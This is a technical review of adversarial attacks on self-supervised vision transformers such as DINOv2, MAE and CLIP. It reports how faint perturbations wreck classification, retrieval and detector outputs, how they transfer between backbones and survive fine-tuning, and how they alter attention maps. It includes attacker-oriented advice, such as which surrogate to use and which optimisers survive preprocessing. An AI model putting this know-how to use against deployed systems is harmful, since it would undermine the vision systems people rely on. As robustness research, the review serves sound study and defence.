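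An attack on the last [CLS] token still hurts segmentation because the perturbation can reach [CLS] only by changing the patch tokens. Attacking both kinds of token at once did not help. In a separate comparison on the same model, accuracy fell to 0.1 per cent under the patch attack and 2.0 per cent under the combined attack, perhaps because the combined attack uses part of a fixed perturbation budget on [CLS].

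The patch attack is almost as effective without the task head as with it. An attack that used the classification head reduced accuracy to 0.0 per cent, and the difference between attacking with and without the head was also small in segmentation.

### Searching with a perturbed photograph

Image retrieval needs no trained head. The system compares the features of a query photograph with those of every photograph in a collection and ranks them by similarity. The Revisited Oxford benchmark tests this on photographs of buildings in Oxford. Its score, mean average precision, is 100 per cent if every search ranks all the matching photographs first.

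The attack of Pulfer and colleagues lowered this score for DINOv2 ViT-S from 82.1 to 0.6 per cent on the easy set and from 41.4 to 0.5 per cent on the hard one. ViT-B and ViT-L also fell below 2 per cent on the easy set. The largest model, ViT-G, which has more than a billion parameters, fell from 85.2 to 7.4 per cent, measurably better than the smaller models but still too low for a usable search engine.

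Retrieval favours the attacker because the attack's loss and the search ranking both depend on feature similarity. When *Dithering Defense* targets retrieval directly, it uses the same kind of loss, without centring, and gets almost the same result, with the retrieval score falling from 84.5 to 0.5. A low retrieval score therefore confirms that the features have moved, but it is weaker evidence that the attack would break an unrelated task.

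Pulfer and colleagues also attacked two encoders trained on pairs of images and texts, CLIP and SigLIP. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its features with those of a written description of each class. Its accuracy on ImageNetV2 fell from 55.95 to 0.03 per cent. SigLIP supplies image features to a language model called PaliGemma. The attacker disturbed only SigLIP's output and never had to run the language model. PaliGemma's accuracy fell from 76.9 to 41.6 per cent on open questions about images, and from 95.9 to 76.0 per cent on yes/no questions. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from questions that a language model can answer, or guess, without the picture.

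### Attacking a different backbone

So far the attacker has known exactly which backbone the target uses. To find out what happens otherwise, Pulfer and colleagues computed perturbations on each of their 18 backbones and tested them on all the others. The sources and targets in this excerpt from their results are ViT-B models, and the numbers are accuracies on Imagenette in per cent:

| Attack computed on | DINO | DINOv2 | MAE | MSN |
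|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.0 | 90.5 | 71.5 | 85.8 |
| DINO | 5.4 | 88.0 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| DINOv2 | 84.6 | 0.2 | 69.7 | 85.8 |
| MAE | 84.1 | 90.5 | 6.2 | 85.1 |
| MSN | 64.6 | 88.7 | 60.5 | 9.9 |
| iBOT | 70.1 | 86.6 | 60.4 | 80.5 |

At 40 dB, most perturbations made for one backbone have little effect on another. One that ruins DINOv2's accuracy leaves MSN's unchanged. Across all 18 models, no perturbation made for a different backbone brought accuracy below 39.3 per cent.

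DINO and MSN are partial exceptions. Among attacks from outside the DINO family, the one from MSN ViT-B was the most effective against DINO ViT-B. The study's pictures of altered attention maps come from this pair, so they may not be typical. DINO and MSN are both student-teacher methods trained on ImageNet, so their features may depend on similar patterns. But DINOv2 also learns from a teacher, and attacks from DINO hardly affect it. DINOv2 was trained on different data and uses 14-pixel instead of 16-pixel patches, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

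Within the DINOv2 family, attacks transfer much better from the largest model to the smaller ones than from the smallest to the largest. An attack computed on ViT-G reduced accuracy to 39.3 per cent on ViT-L, 57.1 per cent on ViT-B and 73.7 per cent on ViT-S, while one computed on ViT-S left ViT-G at 91.9 per cent. The smaller models were trained to imitate the largest, which may be why they partly share its weaknesses. An attacker who knew only that the target was a DINOv2 model would do best to compute the attack on ViT-G.

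Stronger attacks transfer much better. In a further test, Pulfer and colleagues lowered the PSNR to 32 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of 6.4 grey levels instead of 2.55, and compared three ways of optimising the same loss. All the perturbations came from iBOT ViT-B:

| Attack | MSN | MAE | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 40 dB | 80.5 | 60.4 | 86.6 |
| PGD, 32 dB | 75.1 | 49.5 | 85.5 |
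| MI-FGSM, 32 dB | 50.5 | 38.3 | 80.0 |
| SIA, 32 dB | 17.9 | 13.5 | 39.2 |

MI-FGSM adds momentum, so each step also depends on earlier gradients. SIA makes several copies of the image, randomly transforms blocks of each copy, for example by flipping, rotating or resizing them, and averages the gradients. This makes the attack less dependent on the exact response of one network. The larger budget alone made only a modest difference to PGD, so most of the improvement in the table comes from the optimiser. This comparison covers only 32 dB, so it doesn't show how well SIA would transfer at 40 dB.

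### After fine-tuning

Many developers adapt a public backbone to their own data. Full fine-tuning updates all the backbone's parameters, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original matrices unchanged and adds a small trained correction to some of them. Pulfer and colleagues used rank-8 corrections to the query and value matrices. For a 768 × 768 matrix, such a correction has 12,288 parameters, about 2 per cent of the number in the matrix.

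They then computed task-agnostic attacks on the public backbones and tested them on adapted copies that classify ImageNet images. Accuracy on Imagenette, in per cent, was:

| Backbone | Frozen | After low-rank adaptation | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| MAE | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MSN | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |

Low-rank adaptation offers little protection, while full fine-tuning appears to stop the attack almost completely. The comparison gives no clean scores for the adapted models, but the fully tuned DINOv2 scores 92.4 per cent under attack, above the frozen model's 90.5 on clean images, so the loss is probably small. Attacks that used a classification head on the public backbone transferred somewhat better to the fully tuned versions of MAE and MSN, leaving them at 77.1 and 75.7 per cent. This makes sense because the tuned models perform the same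 classification task.

Full fine-tuning is not a reliable defence, though. Zheng and colleagues attacked fully fine-tuned models on ten classification datasets and caused errors on 88 per cent of images for DINO and 95 per cent for MAE. With low-rank adaptation, the error rate for DINO was 94 per cent. Their method first attacks layer 1 for three steps. If the average token similarity stays above 0.25, it attacks all layers from the fourth to the last together, picks the four whose features moved furthest and restarts the attack on those.

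The two studies disagree sharply on MAE, and the budget is a likely reason. Zheng and colleagues allow changes of 10/255. If every pixel value changed by that much, the PSNR would be about 28 dB, with 15 times the squared error of a 40 dB image. They also choose the layers, use other datasets and count images that the model would have misclassified anyway as successes. The success rate for DINO ranged from 37 per cent on pictures of house numbers to 99 per cent on the small photographs of CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning therefore seems to make attacks harder by an amount that depends on the data, so the 92.4 per cent figure is not a guarantee.

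Against some backbones, an attacker can use the same perturbation on every image. Zheng and colleagues also tested an older method that does this, and it caused errors on 95 per cent of images with fully fine-tuned MAE models but only 23 per cent with DINO.

To compare how much different pieces of knowledge help an attacker, Arakelyan and colleagues trained 352 classifiers from 21 public backbones and attacked each one through other models built on the same backbone. The attacks weakened most when the attacker didn't know whether the owner had tuned the whole network or only the head. Not knowing the dataset had the next largest effect, and not knowing the number of layers in the head hardly mattered. When the owner had trained only the head, the attacks were nearly as strong as white-box attacks.

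They also report that their backbone attack, which uses only the public weights, works well regardless of how the owner tuned the model. This seems to conflict with the 92.4 per cent above, but most of their backbones are convolutional networks and only two are transformers. They claim that the attack beats a strong black-box method, but they allowed that method only 10 queries per image and note that such methods typically need between 1,000 and 100,000.

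### When moving the features is not enough

A large change in the features does not necessarily change the answer. Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone is All You Need*, attacked detectors that decide whether a picture is real or AI-generated. They compared a white-box attack, the backbone attack of Arakelyan and colleagues, and a method of their own. Their method uses the public backbone and a small substitute head, which they trained on real and generated images without seeing the detector's head. All three attacks had a limit of 8/255. The table gives the percentage of correctly classified images on which each one succeeded:

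| Backbone of the detector | Features only | Substitute head | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Swin | 51 | 99 | 100 |
| DINOv2 | 28 | 56 | 62 |

With only two possible answers, features that move in a direction unrelated to the decision may end up on the wrong side about half the time. The results for CLIP and Swin (a transformer that Musso and colleagues describe as often supervised) fit this. In a task with 1,000 classes, almost any large movement leads to a wrong answer. Knowing the task was enough to close most of the gap, even without the real head. A 50 per cent success rate is still a serious problem for the detector's owner. Under the features-only attack, the CLIP detector's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random fake above a random real image) fell from 0.88 to 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

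DINOv2 resisted the attacks best. Musso and colleagues suggest that its training objectives and registers make its features more stable, but they did not test this separately. Their white-box attack failed on 38 per cent of images even when it used the detector's own head. This may reflect weak optimisation as much as DINOv2's robustness, because they took only 14 steps. Pulfer and colleagues took 50 and reduced a DINOv2 classifier's accuracy to 0.0 per cent at a PSNR of 40 dB.

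### What a user of an unchanged backbone should assume

When a system uses a public backbone without retraining it, keeping the head secret gives little protection in tasks with many classes, and somewhat more in two-class tasks that depend on subtle features. If several heads share one pass through the backbone, a single perturbed image can disrupt all of them. Keeping secret which backbone the system uses helps more, at least against faint perturbations, but only a few backbones are popular, and an attacker with some access to the system could try them one by one.

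The attacker also has to control the pixels that reach the network. Pulfer and colleagues note that their perturbations do not survive resizing or flipping, which would limit their use against systems that process uploads first. Later results from the same group show that this depends on the optimiser. In *Dithering Defense*, mirroring the attacked photographs before the Oxford search restored the score to 82.0 per cent after PGD, but only to 40.5 after MI-FGSM and 4.0 after SIA. Ordinary image processing may therefore stop a simple attack but have almost no effect on one designed to withstand it.

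None of these studies attacked DINOv3. Its weights are public, so an attacker could run the same algorithm on it without modification. But DINOv3 differs from DINOv2 in its size, training data and use of Gram anchoring, so the DINOv2 figures may not apply to it.

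## What happens to the attention maps under attack?

A perturbation computed on one self-supervised transformer can visibly change the attention maps of another. Pulfer and colleagues perturbed COCO photographs to push MSN ViT-B's features away from their original values, then passed the attacked images to DINO ViT-B. The attacked images differ only slightly from the originals, with a PSNR of 40 dB, but DINO's [CLS] attention maps look clearly different.

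The attack had no access to DINO, and its loss had no attention term. An attacker can therefore disturb a model's maps as a side effect of attacking another model's features. The evidence is a set of selected pictures without a score, so it is unknown how often this happens or how strongly. The pictures are not compared with random noise of the same size, so any 40 dB disturbance might cause some of the change. The description omits the layer and the attention head. MSN is also an unusually effective surrogate for DINO.

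The pictures also don't show whether the attack harms models that use DINO's features. Pulfer and colleagues only "suspect" that it harms segmentation and detection models. They measured segmentation for the same pair of models, but on PASCAL VOC, so readers can't match those scores to the maps.

*Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) also relies on pictures to show altered attention, for an attack built on the features of DINO and MAE. In an ablation, the attack transferred better when it also used these models' attention maps, but worse when it used a supervised transformer's maps. Self-supervised attention seems to help an attacker find the parts of an image that matter to many networks, but the ablation doesn't measure how much the attack changes the maps.

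### One visible patch

Older evidence comes from a much more conspicuous attack on supervised transformers. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, replaced one 16 × 16 patch with noise and optimised the noise over 10,000 steps, with no limit on the pixel values. They compared DeiT-small, a vision transformer, with ResNet50, a convolutional network of similar size that they trained in the same way. The single patch, about 0.5 per cent of the image, fooled DeiT-small on 61.5 per cent of images and ResNet50 on 30.6 per cent.

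Their pictures show DeiT's attention moving to the attacked patch. When they applied ordinary corruptions such as noise or blur to patches on the main object, the attention moved away from those patches instead.

The accompanying scores are less dramatic. They are based on input gradients, which describe how strongly each pixel affects the class score, rather than on attention weights. The attacked patch accounted for 1.98 per cent of the total gradient in DeiT-small and 0.42 per cent in ResNet50. The DeiT-small figure is about four times the average of 0.51 per cent per patch, but 98 per cent of the gradient was still elsewhere. When Gu and colleagues later derive a defence, they assume the attacked patch's attention weight is close to 1, which these scores don't establish.

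A local patch can do things that a faint change to the whole image can't. If every value in one patch changes by 128 grey levels, the PSNR of the whole image is about 29 dB, with 13 times the squared error of a 40 dB image. All of that error enters through a single token, whose key can change a great deal and is used by every row of the attention matrix. The change must be large to capture attention. If the other 196 tokens in a row have equal scores, the patch needs a score 5.3 higher than theirs to take half the weight.

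A 40 dB attack on the whole image makes a much smaller change, but to every patch, so there are no unperturbed patches for attention to move away from. The attack can still rearrange the map by raising some scores and lowering others.

Gu and colleagues also tried a faint version of the single patch, with pixel changes limited to 8/255. It fooled DeiT-tiny, a smaller model, on 11.2 per cent of images, compared with 63.3 per cent without the limit. The pictures of captured attention come from the unlimited version. The attack also depends on how the patch lines up with the token grid. When they shifted a finished patch by one pixel, it fooled DeiT-small on only 0.27 per cent of images. A shift of 16 pixels, which lines the patch up with the next token, raised this to 8.43 per cent. They call this "highly effective", though it is far below the 61.5 per cent for the unshifted patch.

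Later attacks include attention directly in the loss. *Patch-Fool* (2022) and *Give Me Your Attention* both do this for a single patch. Sun, Nwodo and colleagues (2024) note in *ViTGuard* that *Patch-Fool* uses the attention weights after softmax, while *Give Me Your Attention* uses the scores before it. When a patch has almost no attention weight, small changes in its score barely change that weight, so a loss on the scores probably gives the attacker a more useful gradient at the start.

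### Numbers for faint attacks

Literature searches for 2025 and 2026 found no study that measures how much an attack changes the attention maps of DINO, DINOv2, DINOv3 or MAE. The closest measurement is for the supervised DeiT-S, in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022). The paper compares three attacks at about 50 dB, where the typical change is 0.8 grey levels. One attack changes pixel values directly. The other two split the image into waves of different frequencies, and one changes the waves' strength (magnitude) while the other changes their position (phase).

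The average Pearson correlation between the clean and attacked maps was 0.918 for the pixel attack, 0.886 for the phase attack and 0.873 for the magnitude attack. The paper states that the phase attack moved attention most and links this to that attack's greater success, but its averages show that the magnitude attack moved attention slightly more. The paper gives no correlation for random noise at 50 dB, or between the maps of unrelated photographs, which may already be similar if attention tends to favour the centre.

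Sun and colleagues use shifts in attention to detect attacks. They hide part of an image, let an MAE model reconstruct it, and measure the distance between the attention maps of the original and the reconstruction. Reconstruction also changes the map of a normal image, so they set the alarm threshold at a distance that only 1 or 5 per cent of normal images exceed. They report that the better of their two detectors separates attacked images from normal ones almost perfectly on three collections of small photographs. The second detector compares [CLS] features, so this result doesn't show how well attention maps work alone. They use MAE only to reconstruct the images, and the attacks target a separate classifier.

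Other work uses faint perturbations to attack attention directly. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) damages both the attention and the final features of CLIP and vision transformers at the same time. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) pushes the encoder attention of detection transformers towards a chosen pattern, and several very different patterns degrade detection. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) reports that the highlighted regions in the attention maps of a detection transformer's encoder shrink under PGD, though the evidence is again visual.

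### Same answer, different explanation

People often read a heatmap as an explanation of a network's prediction, so an attacker may want to change the map without changing the prediction. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) showed that one perturbation can fool both a network and the method used to explain it. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) change the explanation while keeping the prediction the same.

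Their target is CLIP, and their map shows how closely each patch's features match a written description. In one example, the loss pulls the patch features towards the word "ground", while another term keeps the [CLS] features on the correct answer, "bench". The results for CLIP's ViT-B/16 were:

| Images | Cosine similarity of [CLS], clean and attacked | Overlap (IoU) of the brightest patches |
|---|---|---|
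| ImageNet | 0.805 | 0.487 |
| Flickr30k | 0.935 | 0.841 |
| COCO | 0.977 | 0.611 |

An IoU of 0.611 between two equally large sets means they share about 76 per cent of their patches. On Flickr30k the share is about 91 per cent. The average shift is therefore much smaller than in the most striking pictures. The attack is hard to compare with the 40 dB experiments because its algorithm limits how many pixels change, while the number and size of the steps determine how much each pixel can change.

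These maps compare patch features with text and contain no attention weights, so the result shows that an attacker can alter CLIP's patch features while barely changing [CLS]. For DINO, an attacker could try a similar loss, with one term that changes the attention map and another that keeps the features the same.

*Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2023) addresses defence and defines a trustworthy map largely by its stability. In a replication on supervised models, Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, restate the definition as two conditions. The k brightest patches must stay largely the same under every permitted change to the input, and so must the predicted probabilities. They object that this definition covers only stability. A network that produced the same map for every image would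 satisfy the first condition perfectly.

*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) examines CLIP models after adversarial fine-tuning, or training on attacked images. Their first-layer attention concentrates on bright spots or blank areas of the background, largely regardless of the objects in the picture. Such a map barely changes under attack, but it is useless for finding an object.

### Measuring attention shift

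To compare two maps, first rescale the patch weights in each to sum to one. Call the clean map p and the attacked map q. Useful measures include:

- **Jensen–Shannon divergence:** ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ), where m is the average of p and q. It is 0 for identical maps and 1 if no patch has weight in both.
- **Rank correlation:** compares only the order of the patches, from brightest to darkest. It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.
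- **Top-k overlap:** the share of the k brightest patches that the two maps have in common.
- **Overlap with the object mask:** compares each map with a human-drawn outline. Kurek and colleagues do this on 4,276 ImageNet images, keeping all pixels above the map's mean.

These measures can disagree completely. For example, suppose six patches have clean attention weights of (0.20, 0.18, 0.17, 0.16, 0.15, 0.14), and the object covers the first two. Attack A changes the weights to (0.70, 0.10, 0.08, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03), and attack B reverses their order to (0.14, 0.15, 0.16, 0.17, 0.18, 0.20).

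| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Share of weight that moved | 50% | 10% |
| Pearson correlation | 0.82 | −0.97 |
| Rank correlation | 1 | −1 |
| Top-2 overlap | 100% | 0% |
| Weight on the object (clean: 38%) | 80% | 29% |

Attack A is far worse when measured by divergence, but it has no effect when measured by rank correlation or top-2 overlap, and it even moved weight onto the object. The measured effect also depends on the threshold used to make the mask. If the mask consists of the highest-weighted patches that together hold at least 60 per cent of the weight, as in the main text of the original DINO paper, the clean mask has four patches and the mask after attack A has only one.

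The choice of measure should depend on what the map is for. Later layers use the attention weights themselves, so divergence is the natural measure of how much the attack changes them. Someone who turns the map into a mask should compare the masks before and after the attack. Rank correlation is least reliable for nearly flat maps like this one, where differences of one or two percentage points determine the order.

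Pearson correlation has a different weakness, which is that it can stay high after much of the attention weight has moved. Under attack A it is still 0.82 after half the weight has moved, so the values of about 0.9 for DeiT-S don't rule out a substantial shift. High-norm tokens would make it even less informative. If one background patch holds half the weight before and after an attack, the correlation can stay above 0.99 even if the attack shuffles the weights of all the other patches.

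### Layer, attention head and noise

A shift measured in one layer may not hold in the next. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared clean images with blurred and noisy ones in a supervised ViT-B/16. Despite its title, the study used no adversarial attacks. It measured the entropy of attention, which is high when attention is spread out and low when it is concentrated, and averaged it over all heads and queries. On the blurred and noisy images, attention was more concentrated in the early layers and more diffuse in the later ones, so averaging over layers would cancel part of the effect. Entropy also ignores location, so it wouldn't change under attack B, which reverses the map but keeps the same six weights.

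Averaging over attention heads can also hide changes. If two heads swap maps under attack, their average stays the same, although each head now processes the image differently. An average loses more information when the maps differ from head to head, as they do in DINO. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* shows that the last-layer heads of an ordinary supervised DeiT-S produce sparse, similar maps, while those of an adversarially trained DeiT-S respond to different parts of the image, much as DINO's do. A study of DINO should therefore report each head separately.

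Attention rollout, which both Gu and colleagues and the DeiT-S study used, averages the attention heads in each layer and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers. Before multiplying, the usual version replaces each averaged matrix A with ½A + ½I, where I is the identity matrix, to account for the residual connections. The rollout map estimates how information from each patch reaches [CLS] over the whole network, but it leaves out the values and the MLPs. A rollout map and a last-layer map can therefore respond differently to the same attack.

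Whichever map a study uses, it needs to compare the attack with random noise of equal size. Adding or subtracting 2.55 grey levels at random gives a PSNR of 40 dB before rounding, and the noisy image should be saved and reloaded in the same way as the attacked one. An attack that moves 12 per cent of the attention weight has added little if noise moves 10 per cent, but it has a strong effect if noise moves only 1 per cent. Comparing maps from unrelated photographs would give the upper end of the scale. COCO includes object masks, so anyone repeating the MSN-to-DINO experiment could also check whether the attack moves attention off the objects or only within them.

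## Do the changes in attention cause the changes in features?

An attack can change a network's attention maps and its output tokens at the same time, but this doesn't show which change causes the other. The change in attention may cause the change in features, if the perturbation alters the attention scores and tokens then collect information from the wrong patches. Alternatively, the perturbation may mainly alter the values and the MLP outputs, and attention may change only because later layers compute their queries and keys from the damaged tokens. Both changes may also come from a few unusual tokens, such as the high-norm tokens in DINOv2, which attract attention and influence many other tokens.

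A defence that keeps attention stable should protect the features if shifts in attention are what corrupt them. But if the corruption comes from changes in the value vectors, a network with perfectly stable attention maps could still fail.

### A loss on the attention scores

In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues split the derivative of an attention head's output into an attention part and a value part to see which contributes more to the gradient. They computed the ratio of the first to the second on 100 ImageNet images for six supervised vision transformers. In the first eight layers, the median ratio was between 0.027 and 0.080, so the attention part was typically at least twelve times smaller than the value part. In layer 12, the ratio ranged from 0.10 to 0.47.

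For very small perturbations, changes in the values therefore seem to matter more than changes in attention in most layers, though attention becomes more important near the output. But a median can hide individual tokens for which attention dominates. The ratio also describes the clean image, so it may not hold as PGD moves away from that image.

Lovisotto and colleagues draw a different lesson from the small ratios. Because softmax often responds weakly to small score changes, gradient attacks tend to ignore attention even where a large change would do great harm. They therefore apply a loss to the scores before softmax:

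L = (1/n) Σ_j (q_j · k_p) / √d

Here p is the patch that the attacker controls, and the sum runs over all n queries in one attention head. Maximising L moves the patch's key towards the queries, so more tokens attend to the patch. The full attack combines the losses from all heads and layers with a smooth maximum, log Σ exp(L), which gives the most influence to the heads and layers where L is already large. A variant uses only the [CLS] query.

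One key can attract almost every query because queries and keys often form two separate clusters, so a key that moves towards the query cluster gets closer to all the queries at once. Training makes this easier. In the first layer of DeiT-B, the combined query–key matrix stretches some directions by a factor of 175, compared with 0.8 before training.

To test the loss, Lovisotto and colleagues put a 16 × 16 patch in the top-left corner of 1,000 ImageNet images, with no limit on its pixel values. The patch covers 0.5 per cent of a 224-pixel image. The table gives robust accuracy, the percentage of images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Cross-entropy is the usual classification loss, and both attacks use momentum:

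| Model | No attack | Cross-entropy only | With the score loss for [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 73.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | 86.4 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-T | 69.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B, 384 pixels | 82.0 | 41.7 | 40.6 |

The paper's main result is that such a patch can reduce a vision transformer's accuracy to 0 per cent. This happens with ViT-T, but plain cross-entropy also reduces that model to 0 per cent, so the result is not evidence about the role of attention. The score loss makes a clearer difference for ViT-B at 384 pixels. The loss from *Patch-Fool*, which acts on the weights after softmax, was weaker than cross-entropy alone and left ordinary ViT-B at 17.5 per cent.

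Even where the score loss helps the attack, it doesn't isolate the effect of attention, because the same patch supplies both the key that the queries attend to and the value they retrieve. Further tests suggest that capturing attention is not enough by itself. When Lovisotto and colleagues aimed the score loss at a single layer of ViT-B, robust accuracy was 0.0 per cent for layer 1 but 39.1 per cent for layer 2. Cross-entropy alone gives 3.1 per cent, so adding the score loss at layer 2 apparently weakened the attack. They don't report how much attention the patch captured in each case, and the score loss may simply have interfered with the optimisation.

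In the other test, the attacker tried to make the model predict one particular wrong class. On ViT-B, adding the score loss for [CLS] raised the success rate only from 42.7 to 43.6 per cent. Such a small gain would be expected if attention determines how much of the patch reaches the other tokens and the value determines what they receive. Lovisotto and colleagues suspect instead that the two losses need a different balance in this setting.

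### Putting one clean token back

The best evidence for the attention route comes from DETR, an object detector in which a convolutional backbone feeds a transformer. Lovisotto and colleagues attacked it using the score loss in the first encoder layer and no loss on the detector's output. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which combines how many objects the model finds with how accurately its boxes fit. On 100 COCO images, a 64 × 64 patch lowered the mAP of one DETR version from 54.41 to 2.05. A cross-entropy attack lowered it only to 31.76.

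The patch covers up to 0.64 per cent of the image, slightly more than in the classification test. Only one of the four DETR versions, the one with an undilated ResNet101 backbone, fell below 3 mAP. The other three scored between 10.18 and 29.52 mAP under the same attack, and with a 48 × 48 patch the lowest score among the four was 12.85. Lovisotto and colleagues suspect that DETR is especially fragile where the convolutional backbone passes its large activations to the first encoder layer, a connection that DINO doesn't have.

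They then replaced the one token that the attack targets with its clean version, just before the encoder, and measured the mAP again:

| Attack on DETR with ResNet101 | mAP under attack | mAP with one clean token put back |
|---|---|---|
| Score loss only | 2.05 | 50.71 |
| Score loss and cross-entropy | 2.07 | 48.85 |
| Cross-entropy only | 31.76 | 33.35 |

Restoring a single token, out of at least 625, recovers 93 per cent of the lost mAP after the score attack but only 7 per cent after the cross-entropy attack. Both attacks target the same detector with a patch of the same size in the same place, but they reduce mAP through different tokens. The cause of the feature shift therefore depends on the attack as well as the model, so evidence from an attack aimed at attention can't show how an ordinary attack works.

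The test traces the damage to a token, but not specifically to that token's attention weights. Replacing the attacked token with a clean one restored its query, key and value together, because the encoder computes all three from the token. Restoring only the key and keeping the attacked value would have separated the effect of the attention weights from that of the value.

### Queries, keys and values in DINO and MAE

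The attack dSVA, from *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, does work on self-supervised transformers. Wu, Tan and colleagues trained a generator, a network that turns a photograph into an attacked photograph in one pass, on the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet. The attack's budget is 10/255, and the generator's loss is the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked features of DINO and MAE. These features can be the queries, keys, values or output tokens of a chosen layer. They then counted how often the attacked images fooled twelve other models.

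The method uses attention only to weight patch features, and no term in its loss rewards a change in the attention map. It averages the clean image's [CLS] attention maps over all heads and multiplies each patch's features by its average weight, so patches that receive more attention count more. This works only if the cosine is computed over all patches together, because the weight would cancel out in a separate cosine for each patch.

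The keys gave the best transfer for DINO, though not by much, and the queries gave the best for MAE. The output tokens did worse than the internal vectors in both models, especially in MAE. Transfer tended to improve with depth up to layer 10 and dropped at layer 11. The attention guide generally helped, but it sometimes weakened the attack slightly when the generator used both models, mainly against targets that were already easy to fool. Attacks that used both models were usually much stronger than attacks that used one. The combined attack fooled the transformer Swin-B on 59.8 per cent of images, compared with 33.1 for DINO alone and 47.4 for MAE alone.

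Keys help to determine attention, but their success with DINO doesn't favour the attention route, for two reasons. A layer computes its keys and values from the same tokens, so an attack that changes the keys will usually change the values too. Keys can also change without affecting attention. If an attack adds the same vector c to every key, all the scores in row i change by the same amount, q_i · c/√d, which leaves the weights unchanged. Wu and colleagues attribute the success of keys and queries to their having less noise than values and tokens. Their experiment measures which features other models share, so it doesn't show what causes the damage inside DINO.

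More usefully, their comparison with older methods indicates that an attacker can find effective perturbations without knowing how they will change attention. The PNA attack skips the gradient through attention, so it searches for a perturbation as if the attention weights were constant. Computed on a supervised ViT-B/16, PNA perturbations fooled the twelve target models on 46.5 per cent of images on average, compared with 44.9 per cent for a standard momentum attack that used the full gradient. The perturbations may still change attention, though, and success against other models is only indirect evidence of what happens in the surrogate ViT.

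Some attacks target both routes. *VIP* (2025) presents an attack that hides parts of an image from vision-language models. One term of its loss lowers the attention weights that the chosen tokens receive, and another shrinks the tokens' values. Running the attack with each term alone would show how much damage each route can do.

### Is concentrated attention fragile?

*PatchGuard* (2025), which presents a method for finding anomalies in images, sorted brain scans into five groups by how widely the last layer of a ViT-B spread its attention. The model was less vulnerable on scans where its attention was more widely spread, with both ordinary and adversarial training.

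This seems to contradict the mathematics of softmax, which responds least to small score changes when one patch has nearly all the weight. Changes in the patches' values can explain the discrepancy. If a token gives all its weight to one patch, a change in that patch's value reaches the output in full, but if it spreads its weight evenly over 100 patches whose values change independently, the output changes by only about a tenth as much. An attacker can avoid this reduction by pushing all 100 values in the same direction, so spread attention offers limited protection. The link is also only a correlation between groups of scans, which may differ in other ways.

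*What Makes VLMs Robust?* uses Shapley values to estimate how much each first-layer attention head contributes to the robustness of an adversarially fine-tuned CLIP. A Shapley value averages the effect of adding a component over many combinations of the others. The heads that helped most attended to plain white areas, whatever the picture showed. White patches also supply similar value vectors in every image, so an attacker has little scope to change either the attention weights or the value vectors. The finding is therefore compatible with both explanations.

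### Tokens with enormous values

High-norm tokens are the obvious candidates for a cause of both changes. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that these tokens appear mostly on uniform background patches and receive much of the [CLS] attention. They also lose most of the information about their own patch and hold information about the whole image instead.

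Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, studied a closely related phenomenon. A massive activation is a single number inside a token that exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In the language model LLaMA2-7B, they found at most four among some 40,000 numbers. The largest was about 2,600, against a median of 0.2. Setting these four to zero lowered average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95 to 36.75 per cent, while setting them to their usual averages left it at 68.94. The model's accuracy depends on these numbers, but they hardly vary with the text, so they act as constants. Once they appear, their tokens receive most of the attention.

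Vision transformers have fewer massive activations than language models. These occur at fixed positions within a token's vector but on different patches from image to image. Sun and colleagues regard them as constants here too, whereas Darcet and colleagues think high-norm tokens store information about the image. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the second view. In DINOv2 ViT-L, a linear classifier that used only a high-norm token reached 84.5 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 73.3 for a central patch and 85.6 for [CLS]. Both views can be right, because a few of the token's 1,024 numbers can stay constant while the rest describe the image.

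Jiang and colleagues also traced how high-norm tokens arise in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, an openly available version of CLIP. The high norms appear after the MLP of layer 6, and strong attention to those tokens follows. Fewer than ten neurons in that MLP are consistently very active at these patches. Jiang and colleagues selected ten such "register neurons" from the early layers, copied each neuron's highest activation to a patch of their choice and set its activation to zero at all other patches. The high norm moved to the chosen patch, and the attention of [CLS] moved with it. Changing random neurons had little effect.

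In this experiment, a change inside a token clearly causes a change in attention. An attack that disturbed the register neurons could rearrange the attention map as a side effect, even if its loss function didn't target the attention scores. But the experiment used deliberate edits on clean images, so it shows that this mechanism exists without showing that attackers use it.

### Registers clean the maps

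When Darcet and colleagues trained DINOv2, OpenCLIP and the supervised DeiT-III with registers, the large values collected in the registers and the outliers disappeared from the patches. Jiang and colleagues achieved much the same result without retraining by adding one token filled with zeros and redirecting the register neurons' activations to it.

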